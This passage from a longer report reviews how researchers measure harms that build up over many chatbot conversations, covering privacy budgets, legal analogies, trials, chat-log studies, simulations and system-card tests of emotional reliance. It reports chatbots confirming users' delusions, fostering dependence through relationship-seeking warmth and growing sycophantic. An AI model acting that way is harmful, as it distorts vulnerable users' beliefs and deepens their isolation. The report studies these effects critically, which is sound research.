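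Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each answer. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much an answer can reveal. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so no answer is more than about 10.5% more likely if the new employee is pregnant than if she isn't.

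If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of a whole list of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The factors therefore multiply, and the epsilons add up. For 100 queries, the total epsilon is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the employer started out thinking there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the woman was pregnant, the answers could raise its estimate this far:

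| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Largest factor | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

These are worst cases. Steinke proves that no smaller total is safe in every case, but in his example the most revealing results occur only if the noise added to every answer is positive, which has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of happening over 100 queries.

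*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) gives a tighter formula for anyone willing to ignore very unlikely results. For k queries and a small allowance δ for failure, the total is √(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1). With 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the total is 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3, and the factor falls from 22,000 to about 550.

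A designer can set a budget for the total. *Every Query Counts* (2020) explains that each query uses up some of the budget, and the system stops answering when none is left. A budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each. In practice, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, according to the US standards agency NIST.

So in at least one field, counting each act separately against a fixed budget does control the total. It works even though the pieces of information interact, because the bound holds whatever the employer does with the answers. But the designer can prove that bound because they choose how much noise to add, and nobody can prove what sixty reassuring replies will do to a lonely person. A fixed budget might also be too strict for her, because she may recover between conversations, whereas an employer is unlikely to forget what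 it has worked out.

### A hostile workplace as one claim

Courts sometimes have to decide, without a formula, whether many small acts amount to one wrong. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black man who had worked for the passenger railway Amtrak, alleged that managers had harassed him and disciplined him more harshly than others because of his race. Federal law gave him 300 days to file a charge, but many of the incidents were older than that when he filed.

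All nine justices agreed that separate decisions, such as firing someone or refusing a promotion, each have their own deadline. But a majority of five held that the acts that create a hostile workplace can together make up a single unlawful practice that lasts for years, even though one act alone, such as a racist joke, may not be enough for a legal claim. If at least one of those acts falls within the 300 days, a court can consider them all.

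Judges decide whether a workplace is hostile by considering how frequent and severe the conduct is, whether it is threatening or humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it unreasonably interferes with the employee's work. The manager who belittles an employee on 250 mornings might therefore lose such a case, but only if he does it because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic.

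The Court also had to say which acts belong to the series, a question that caused trouble for Parfit. It imagined an employee who is harassed on days 1 to 100 and then again on day 401. Despite the 300-day gap, the earlier acts can all be counted with the last one if it is part of the same hostile environment, but not if it is unrelated or the employer has done something in the meantime that breaks the connection. In Morgan's case, the lower court had noted that the incidents were of the same type, happened fairly often and involved the same managers.

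Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the harm was cumulative but thought the law could treat each day in a hostile workplace as a separate occurrence with its own deadline. Otherwise, she argued, an employee could wait ten years to complain, when witnesses might have disappeared and memories faded. The majority replied that employers can defend themselves by showing that an unreasonable delay has harmed them. O'Connor's concern applies to any evaluation of a long series of acts, because evaluators must still be able to find out what happened at the beginning.

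European law also recognises harm that builds up. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page gives the AI Act's reasons for banning certain manipulative and exploitative systems. The significant harm that justifies a ban can include "harms that may be accumulated over time", even if the company did not intend them.

This doesn't ban every chatbot that gradually makes someone worse off. To be banned, the system must also distort people's behaviour, either through manipulative techniques or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. A chatbot that offers a lonely woman honest sympathy every evening might do neither. The recital also doesn't specify how to add up small harms or over what period, so a regulator would have to work that out.

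### What it costs to look at the whole series

A company would have to ask a woman or monitor her calls to find out that she has stopped ringing her sister. Even keeping her conversations for a year creates a detailed record of her private life. Ibrahim and colleagues value chat logs because they show how people really use these systems, but acknowledge that the logs raise serious privacy concerns. Researchers can ask for volunteers instead, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that volunteers may not be typical and that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded.

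False alarms are another problem. If a chatbot has a million users and is harming 1% of them, a monthly check that flags 90% of the harmed users and 5% of the rest will flag 9,000 people who need help and 49,500 who don't. Only about 15% of the warnings will be right. If the errors are independent from month to month, an unharmed user has a 46% chance of getting at least one false warning within a year. Each false warning may be only a minor nuisance, but repeated warnings can add up to a larger one.

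It may also be unclear who is responsible. Suppose a man gets his sixty replies from three different apps, twenty from each. Each company finds a monthly total of 4, below the limit of 10, but his combined total is 12. The companies would have to share information about him to discover this, which would make the privacy problem worse. Even then, they might not know whether the replies had caused his loneliness.

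Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. An app could keep a count of certain kinds of reply on the user's phone, without storing the conversations or sending them to anyone. But the developer wouldn't know what count should cause concern until researchers had followed volunteers long enough to learn how those replies affect people.

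## How are harms that build up over time measured?

Researchers can study how months of conversation affect people by running an experiment, surveying users repeatedly, reading chat logs or simulating the users. A good experiment gives the clearest evidence about causes.

### Giving people a chatbot

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 adults have an average loneliness score of 45 on a scale from 20 to 80. Researchers randomly assign 500 of them to talk to a chatbot every day for eight weeks. The other 500, the control group, don't use one. At the end, loneliness averages 44 among the chatbot users and 42 in the control group.

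The users are less lonely than they were, but the control group shows that they would probably have been even less lonely without the chatbot. So the chatbot did harm in the counterfactual sense, though researchers without a control group would have reported a benefit.

To compare results from different scales, researchers often give an effect size in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If the standard deviation on the loneliness scale is 10 points, a 2-point difference between chatbot users and the control group is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The average chatbot user would then be lonelier than about 58% of the control group, a difference too small to notice by meeting a few people from each group.

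The true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one, because chance decided who ended up in each group. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

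This result doesn't show that the harm built up, because the 2-point gap might have opened in the first week and stayed the same. A gap of 0.25 points after one week, 1 point after four and 2 after eight would be better evidence that it did, so researchers need to measure both groups several times. The average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. Every user might be 2 points lonelier, or one in ten might be 20 points lonelier and the rest unaffected.

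Researchers can also give both groups a chatbot and vary one feature between the groups, such as how much affection it expresses. Mitchell and colleagues list this control over the system's behaviour among the main strengths of trials, and attrition (participants dropping out) among the main weaknesses. If the 100 loneliest chatbot users in the example quit, and their average was 54, the remaining 400 would average 41.5, making the chatbot group look slightly *less* lonely than the control group.

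Trials also usually last only weeks, so a harm that takes a year to develop could easily escape them.

### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can ask a random half of a group of existing companion AI users to stop for a month. This tests people who chose the technology themselves, and it may reveal cravings that nobody would notice while the app was available.

When a trial asks one group to take a break from a chatbot, the result depends heavily on when the researchers measure it. In the first few days, people may feel worse because they miss the chatbot, which would make it look beneficial. After a month, they may still have nobody to call, since friendships that faded over a year don't usually recover in four weeks. The trial would then find no difference between the groups, even if the chatbot had isolated both of them. Such a trial measures how much harm a break undoes, which may be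 much less than the harm already done.

Some people who agree to stop will also carry on in secret. If stopping lowers loneliness by 5 points but 40% of the group carry on, the group improves by only 3 points on average. Leaving those people out of the analysis creates another problem, because people who manage to stop probably differ from people who don't.

### Following the same people

Surveys can follow people for longer than most experiments. Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users score 48 for loneliness and everyone else scores 42. Chatbots may have made the heavy users lonely, or lonely people may have turned to chatbots. The second possibility is called reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause.

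Asking the same people more than once helps show how much of a gap existed before they used chatbots. If the future heavy users scored 47 before anyone had tried a chatbot, and the others scored 42, only 1 point of the 6-point gap appeared afterwards.

Even when surveys show that someone started using a chatbot before becoming lonelier, something else may have caused both. For example, someone whose best friend moves away in March may start using a chatbot in April and feel lonelier by June. Researchers can adjust for events like this only if they think to ask about them. People also drop out of surveys, and surveys miss changes that come and go between them.

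### What chat logs can show

Chat logs record what people do when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that logs alone can't establish causes, because other events in people's lives affect what they write. Companies own most of the logs, so outside researchers can't easily study them.

The dates in a log can matter as much as the words. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who gives ten signs of mental health difficulties. These might reflect curiosity about the subject if they all appear in one conversation, but they might indicate a more dangerous pattern if they are spread over ten weekly conversations. The amount of text could be about the same in both cases, so a system that ignores the dates could miss the difference. But ten signs in one evening could also mean an emergency, so their number and timing are useful only when considered together with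 what the user wrote.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that users were losing touch with reality or with their own values. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values.

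The researchers usually couldn't observe these harms directly, so they mostly measured the potential for them. A language model rated that potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". If the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, the conversation was rated as having severe potential to distort her beliefs. The model also rated how attached the user was to the chatbot and how much she relied on it. A user who said she couldn't get through the day without it would count as severely reliant.

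Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is so large, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for people who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

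Privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single conversations, so it could not show how severe cases were distributed across users. If everyone has 300 conversations a year and the 0.076% that are severe fall on users at random, about 20% of users will have at least one in a year. But if the same people have them every time, only 0.076% of users are affected, each of them 300 times. The cumulative harm could be very different in these two cases, even though the percentage of severe conversations is the same.

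Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated disempowerment compounds, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. They can't test this across conversations with their data, but they found that the potential for distorted beliefs grew as a conversation went on in most of the groups of similar cases they examined.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that relied on user ratings to find harmful conversations might therefore miss some of the worst ones.

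### A simulated month

Simulation lets researchers study a long series of conversations without exposing anyone to harm. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ), a method that simulates a month of conversations between a companion chatbot and a child, teenager or young adult.

At the start of each simulated day, a language model drafts three possible scenes from templates, some designed to provoke a particular risk and others showing everyday life. The program then picks one partly at random. Half the time it favours scenes that fit the user's mood, and otherwise it ignores mood.

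The program stores the simulated user's psychological traits, such as separation anxiety, as numbers from 0 to 1. One model turns these numbers into an inner monologue, and another uses the monologue to play the user. The user and the chatbot can exchange up to seven turns, with reminders of what happened on earlier days.

Each evening, a "director" model reads the conversation and changes each trait by at most 0.2. A user whose separation anxiety is 0.3 can therefore reach at most 0.5 the next day. Shen and colleagues set this limit to prevent implausible jumps, though a trait can still go from 0 to 1 in five days.

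GPT-4.1 scores each day from 0 to 4, where 4 is safest. One of the 24 risks is that a young child will think the chatbot is alive. For this risk, a chatbot gets 0 if it tells the child that it is hurt and might die, and 4 if it explains reassuringly that it has no body and can't feel pain.

When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks back for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off those days. Day 2 can therefore lose a point for a reply that seemed fine at the time but led to a problem on day 5. Shen and colleagues checked the judge against three experts on 100 episodes. Agreement was good, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

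They tested six chatbots on 24 risks with three types of user, who were more or less vulnerable. That makes 432 trials of 30 days each. To see whether safety declined, they calculated the share of trials whose average score so far was at least as high as the first day's score:

Rₜ = 100 × (number of trials in which (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t ≥ s₁) / N

Here sₜ is a trial's score on day t, and N is the number of trials. A trial that scores 3, 4, 2 and 2 has running averages of 3, 3.5, 3 and 2.75, so it counts towards the share on the first three days but not on the fourth.

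They also summarised the whole month by the area under this curve, which is the average height of the curve over the 29 steps from one day to the next:

Area = (1/29) × the sum of (Rₜ + Rₜ₊₁)/2 for t = 1 to 29

By day 30, the share ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety.

### Does the falling curve show a decline?

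The curve would fall even if the chatbots never got worse. It starts at 100% because on day 1 every running average equals the first score. After that, a trial counts only if its later days are on average at least as good as its first. If scores fluctuate randomly and symmetrically around a constant level, about half of the trials meet this condition, so the share drops from 100% to about 50%.

The reported results are close to that. Each chatbot had 72 trials, and the published percentages imply that 203 of the 432 trials, or 47%, still counted on day 30. MiniMax-M2.5's 37.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 49%. The interval just excludes 50%, but this score is the lowest of six, and the lowest will often look unusual by chance.

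Because scores are capped at 4, the share can fall below 50% even without a decline. A trial that starts at 4 can't improve, and a single 3 on any later day brings its running average below 4 for the rest of the month. Average scores in the study were fairly close to the maximum, at about 2.6 to 3.2 depending on the user's age group.

Consider an invented chatbot that scores 4 on half of all days, 3 on 20%, 2 on 20% and 1 on 10%, in random order. Its average is always 3.1, but its curve looks like this:

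| Day | Share of trials at or above their first score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 30 | 45% |

The area under this curve is about 47 for a chatbot that never changes. The six real chatbots had areas from 48.0 to 60.7, so all did slightly better on this measure.

The measure can also rank chatbots in the wrong order. A chatbot that scored 4 on 95% of days and 3 on the rest, at random, would be nearly perfect, but only 26% of its trials would count on day 30. One that scored 0 every day would keep all of its trials and get the maximum area of 100. Shen and colleagues warn that the area must be read alongside the average scores. Doing so would expose the chatbot that always scored 0, but it wouldn't show whether the others had declined.

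Shen and colleagues also conclude that a stable estimate of risk takes about 20 days, or 140 turns, because the curve barely falls after that. But running averages always settle as days accumulate, since one bad day matters less on day 21 than on day 2. The real curves fell more slowly than the invented one, perhaps because some problems took time to develop or because scores on neighbouring days resembled each other.

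The chatbots may still have become less safe over time. One simple test would be to compare the average scores from the first and last weeks. Another would be to shuffle each trial's 30 scores into random orders and recalculate the curve. If the chatbots got worse, the original curve should be lower than most of the shuffled ones.

The average scores are more informative. The chatbots did worst at encouraging young adults to make their own decisions (1.92 out of 4) and to connect with other people (2.06). Emotional dependence was one of the weakest areas overall, but Shen and colleagues think much of that weakness appears early, so a short test might find it.

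These scores describe how chatbots treat simulated users. They don't measure dependence in real children, and a language model determined how much each conversation changed the simulated user. Mitchell and colleagues add that long simulations can drift into unrealistic situations and can't reveal risks missing from the simulator's training data.

### Making conversations longer

Another approach is to vary the length of a conversation and measure how often something goes wrong. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a situation that might provoke a particular harm. Every setting was run separately at one, three, five and seven turns, with ten models playing the companion. The model playing the user was given the harm to provoke, but the model under test was not.

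A conversation counted as unsafe if the companion clearly showed the harmful behaviour at any point. On average, this happened in 9.80% of one-turn conversations, 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. In 83.58% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the harmful behaviour first appeared after the companion's opening reply.

Longer tests find more failures, but this could be simply because they give the model more chances to fail. The timing of the failures helps to check this. Based on the published averages, about 281 of 1,000 seven-turn conversations would be unsafe. About 46 would have their first failure in reply 1, 113 in replies 2 or 3, 78 in replies 4 or 5, and 45 in replies 6 or 7. First failures therefore became less common after the third reply, perhaps because the settings most likely to produce them had already done so.

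The opening replies also failed less often in the seven-turn conversations, about 4.6% of the time compared with 9.8% in the one-turn test. The simulated user may have applied pressure more gradually when it had more turns. If so, comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the opening messages differed too.

Liao and colleagues chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. They also acknowledge that seven turns may not represent a long-term relationship. Their test is better at finding behaviour that doesn't show up in a single reply than at showing what happens over months.

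### Developers' tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI publishes "system cards" that describe how it has tested its models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for replies that break the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card (August 2026) describes a more demanding version, in which simulated users hold extended conversations with the model and react to what it writes. The test grades every reply, rather than only the final one as in OpenAI's standard tests, and reports the share that follow the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the previous ChatGPT model. OpenAI treats the two as comparable, and it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users.

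A small difference in the share of replies that break the policy can matter over a long conversation. If 3.9% of replies broke it at random, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. At 1.1%, 20% would. The violations might instead cluster in a few very bad conversations, which the overall share wouldn't reveal. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so none of these rates applies to normal use.

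The order of the replies matters too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A chatbot that first encourages a delusion and then corrects itself could get the same total as one that starts well and gets steadily worse. The audit also found large differences between the ordinary chat product and the programming interface researchers generally use for automated tests.

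OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18, based on difficult examples from real use. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also describes tests about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is usually clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which is closer to sequence-level evaluation.

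In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again included mental health tests with simulated users. These tests can detect when a chatbot tells a lonely user it is the only friend she needs, but they can't show whether she comes to depend on a chatbot that follows every policy.

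## Does companion AI create dependence that a single conversation does not show?

A chatbot that follows every policy might still create dependence, meaning a continuing pull towards an activity that enjoyment or benefit does not explain. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening is dependent in this sense if he still feels drawn to it after the conversations have become dull and stopped helping, but not if he talks to it because it reliably cheers him up.

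Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the urge to seek it out or carry on. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. One conversation can show how much someone likes a chatbot at first, but researchers have to measure both liking and wanting repeatedly to find out whether the urge to use it outlasts the enjoyment.

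### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbots differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how strongly they invited a personal bond, for example through jokes, expressions of feeling or signs of investment in the user. The researchers call this strength the "dose". They also looked at exposure, which is how often a person encounters the behaviour.

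Users can often override a written instruction to be friendly by asking the chatbot to behave differently, so the researchers instead changed the numbers the model uses internally to represent a conversation. They used pairs of warm and cold replies to find a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. The trial used five settings, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

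In a separate test at slightly stronger settings, simulated users asked the model to change its manner. Its relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that followed written instructions changed by about four points.

The vector that changed warmth also increased sycophancy, the habit of affirming users' views whether or not this is warranted. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Some of the warm chatbots' effects may therefore come from agreeing with users.

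The researchers also randomly decided whether people talked about emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. About 91% of the people who began the conversations finished the month.

### Enjoyment faded and sadness grew

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. People with warm chatbots (settings above 0) gave ratings 11 points higher than people with cold ones (settings below 0) after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from rising ratings of the cold chatbots, and the warm ones lost only about 3 points in a month.

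Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This rating, which they call separation distress, was their main measure of wanting. On average it was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and their estimates imply that the gap between warm and cold widened by roughly 0.9 points a week.

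Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. This looks more like a reaction to the ending than a habit that grew gradually. It also makes the overall rise hard to interpret, because someone whose attachment had not changed since the first week might still feel sadder at the end. The comparison between warm and cold chatbots is more reliable, since everyone faced the same ending.

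One statement about sadness is also a narrow measure of wanting. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to go back. But people with warm chatbots were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start.

Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and the decline was faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, where the early excitement also fades but a healthy attachment deepens and brings benefits.

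Ratings of engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a setting of 0.5, not at the warmest setting. A chatbot that overdoes displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off. Commercial models are close to the peak. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, and scores had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

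The pull did not detectably improve emotional or social health. People with warm and cold chatbots ended the month with the same average emotional health, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm within four weeks. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

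On average, warm chatbots made people want them more without improving their health. Their advantage in enjoyment shrank, but people still found them more engaging at the end, so enjoyment may explain part of users' extra sadness.

### Who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
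|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. But the classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose sadness rose by one point and whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone who came to find the chatbot tedious and was miserable without it.

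The table also shows that wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both, but only 23.0% did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, and the 23.0% alone is not evidence of a distinct group of dependent users.

The comparison between chatbots is more useful. The researchers would expect roughly 25% of people who had a warm chatbot to show this pattern, compared with roughly 21% of those who had a cold one. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. If warmth had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give about 5%, which is borderline.

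The evidence is stronger for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, which is closer to how people use companion AI. This group had one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed policy with a cold chatbot, and the corresponding chance was only 0.2%.

### One conversation compared with twenty

Another 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered more questions about a month later. Some effects of warmth that appeared after four weeks of conversations were absent in this group:

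| Effect of a warm rather than a cold chatbot (points out of 100) | After four weeks of conversations | After one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.8 | +1.3, not significant |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9, not significant |

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through people's behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-conversation group.

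Warmth affected goodbyes only in the month-long study. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots, but the coldest chatbot also received a fair number, so the average difference between warm and cold was not significant. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly decide who had one conversation and who had twenty. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, for example by being more interested in AI. Random assignment makes the comparison of warm and cold chatbots fair within each study, but not the comparison between studies. The difference between 44% and 28% may therefore not be an effect of repeated conversations.

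The timing of the questions also makes the groups hard to compare. The people in the table who had one conversation answered those questions about a month after it, while the others answered at the end of their last session. A single conversation might have had an effect that faded before the questions were asked. A better test would randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty and question everyone the same length of time after their last one.

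The drop from 11 points to 4 is firmer evidence that a single conversation can be misleading, because the same randomly assigned people gave the ratings on different days. Someone who saw only the first day's ratings would have overestimated how much more engaging the warm chatbots would be a month later.

### Training on first impressions

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between replies, typically collected in single interactions. Kirk and colleagues infer that this overestimates how much people will go on liking a relationship-seeking chatbot. The training would be based on an 11-point advantage for warmth that shrinks to 4 points after a month. If the advantage kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about twelve more conversations, but the trial ended too early to tell.

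From their first impressions, people still correctly judged which chatbots were more engaging, but they misjudged how much warmth was worth. The trial didn't train any chatbots on these ratings, so it didn't test the plausible suggestion that such training explains why commercial models have become warmer.

A developer could reduce the error by asking people for ratings after several weeks. Counting how often they come back might increase it, because return visits reflect how much people want to use the AI as well as how much they like it. If warmth makes people more inclined to seek AI companionship, a company that trains for return visits would reward the model for strengthening that desire even when the enjoyment has faded.

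### What people choose to do with ChatGPT

Another four-week trial found much less. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. None of these conditions had a significant effect on emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time with other people.

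People who chose to use the chatbot more reported more dependence, whatever condition they were in, but the dependence could have led them to use it more. Average use was about 5 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported that voice users were less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This is hard to interpret because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who spends six minutes a day is therefore a typical expressive-voice user but a keener text user than most, so comparing the two loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

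The trial also had no control group without AI, and the researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any earlier change.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason why the type of chatbot made so little difference. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT used software to look for emotional cues in the trial's conversations, such as pet names or personal questions. The text chatbot showed these cues more often than even the expressive voice chatbot did. The trial may therefore have compared chatbots that differed more in sound than in how strongly they encouraged users to bond with them.

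The two trials also used different measures. Fang and colleagues used a dependence scale from 1 to 5, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The average after a week was 1.45, close to the minimum. The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other, because it may be easier to make people a little sadder about the end of a conversation than to make them feel they need a chatbot.

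Severe dependence might also affect too few people to change an average. Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that emotional use was highly concentrated among a small share of users. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature showed a given emotional cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. In the top tenth, the cues were common, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, increases in dependence were also clearest among the tenth of people who used ChatGPT most.

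Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most of them, emotional cues stayed about as common or became rarer, while a small group showed more of them over time. This is some evidence that most heavy users don't become more dependent. However, people entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users. If that day was unusually emotional for many of them, their later conversations would tend to contain fewer emotional cues anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives had caused the increases.

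The trial might also have lost some of the people who mattered most, because only 39% of its 2,539 participants completed it.

### Starting again with a new chatbot

Most people in these trials did not have an established AI companion. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 people who had one on Replika or Character.AI. They then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no designed personality. After each conversation, people answered the same questions about the new chatbot that they had answered about their companion.

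On seven-point scales, the new chatbot scored lower than people's own companions by these amounts:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Urge to use it more and more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Restlessness if unable to use it ("withdrawal") | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that, from the third week, people's responses to the new chatbot began to converge on their responses to their own companions. The gap in attachment narrowed after week 2 but ended only slightly smaller than in week 1, so it is fairer to say that people lost some interest in the second week and then regained it. The gap in withdrawal, the measure closest to dependence, never narrowed. By the fourth week, 26 of the 110 people had dropped out, perhaps because they liked the new chatbot least.

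In the first week, people who felt strongly about their own companion tended to respond strongly to a chatbot they had just met. A tester who saw intense feelings in a first conversation might therefore attribute them to the new chatbot when they came from a bond formed elsewhere. This could also affect ordinary trials. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.

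### Is "dependence" the right word?

Some researchers think the evidence already justifies talking about addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research by Karen Shen and colleagues, who found that some people develop addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect their daily lives. They suggest that chatbot design contributes, because a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly, with little effort from the user. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* adds that chatbots share several features with established behavioural addictions, such as constant availability and rapid personal feedback.

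A product can be tempting without being addictive. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* treats AI addiction as an emerging behavioural addiction, but acknowledges that it is not a recognised diagnosis in the psychiatric manual DSM-5.

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which concluded that 12 studies had shown neither true attachment to AI nor a distinct addiction to it. The reviewers used strict definitions of both. In classic attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, use them as a secure base to explore from and feel distress when separated. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real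 harm.

The review is not exhaustive, it covers research only up to 2025, and the records of its original search no longer exist. But its definitions are useful for judging the newer evidence. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is close to turning to it when distressed. They did not test whether the chatbot gave people a secure base. They also could not easily observe a loss of control, because the trial fixed when and for how long people talked to the chatbot.

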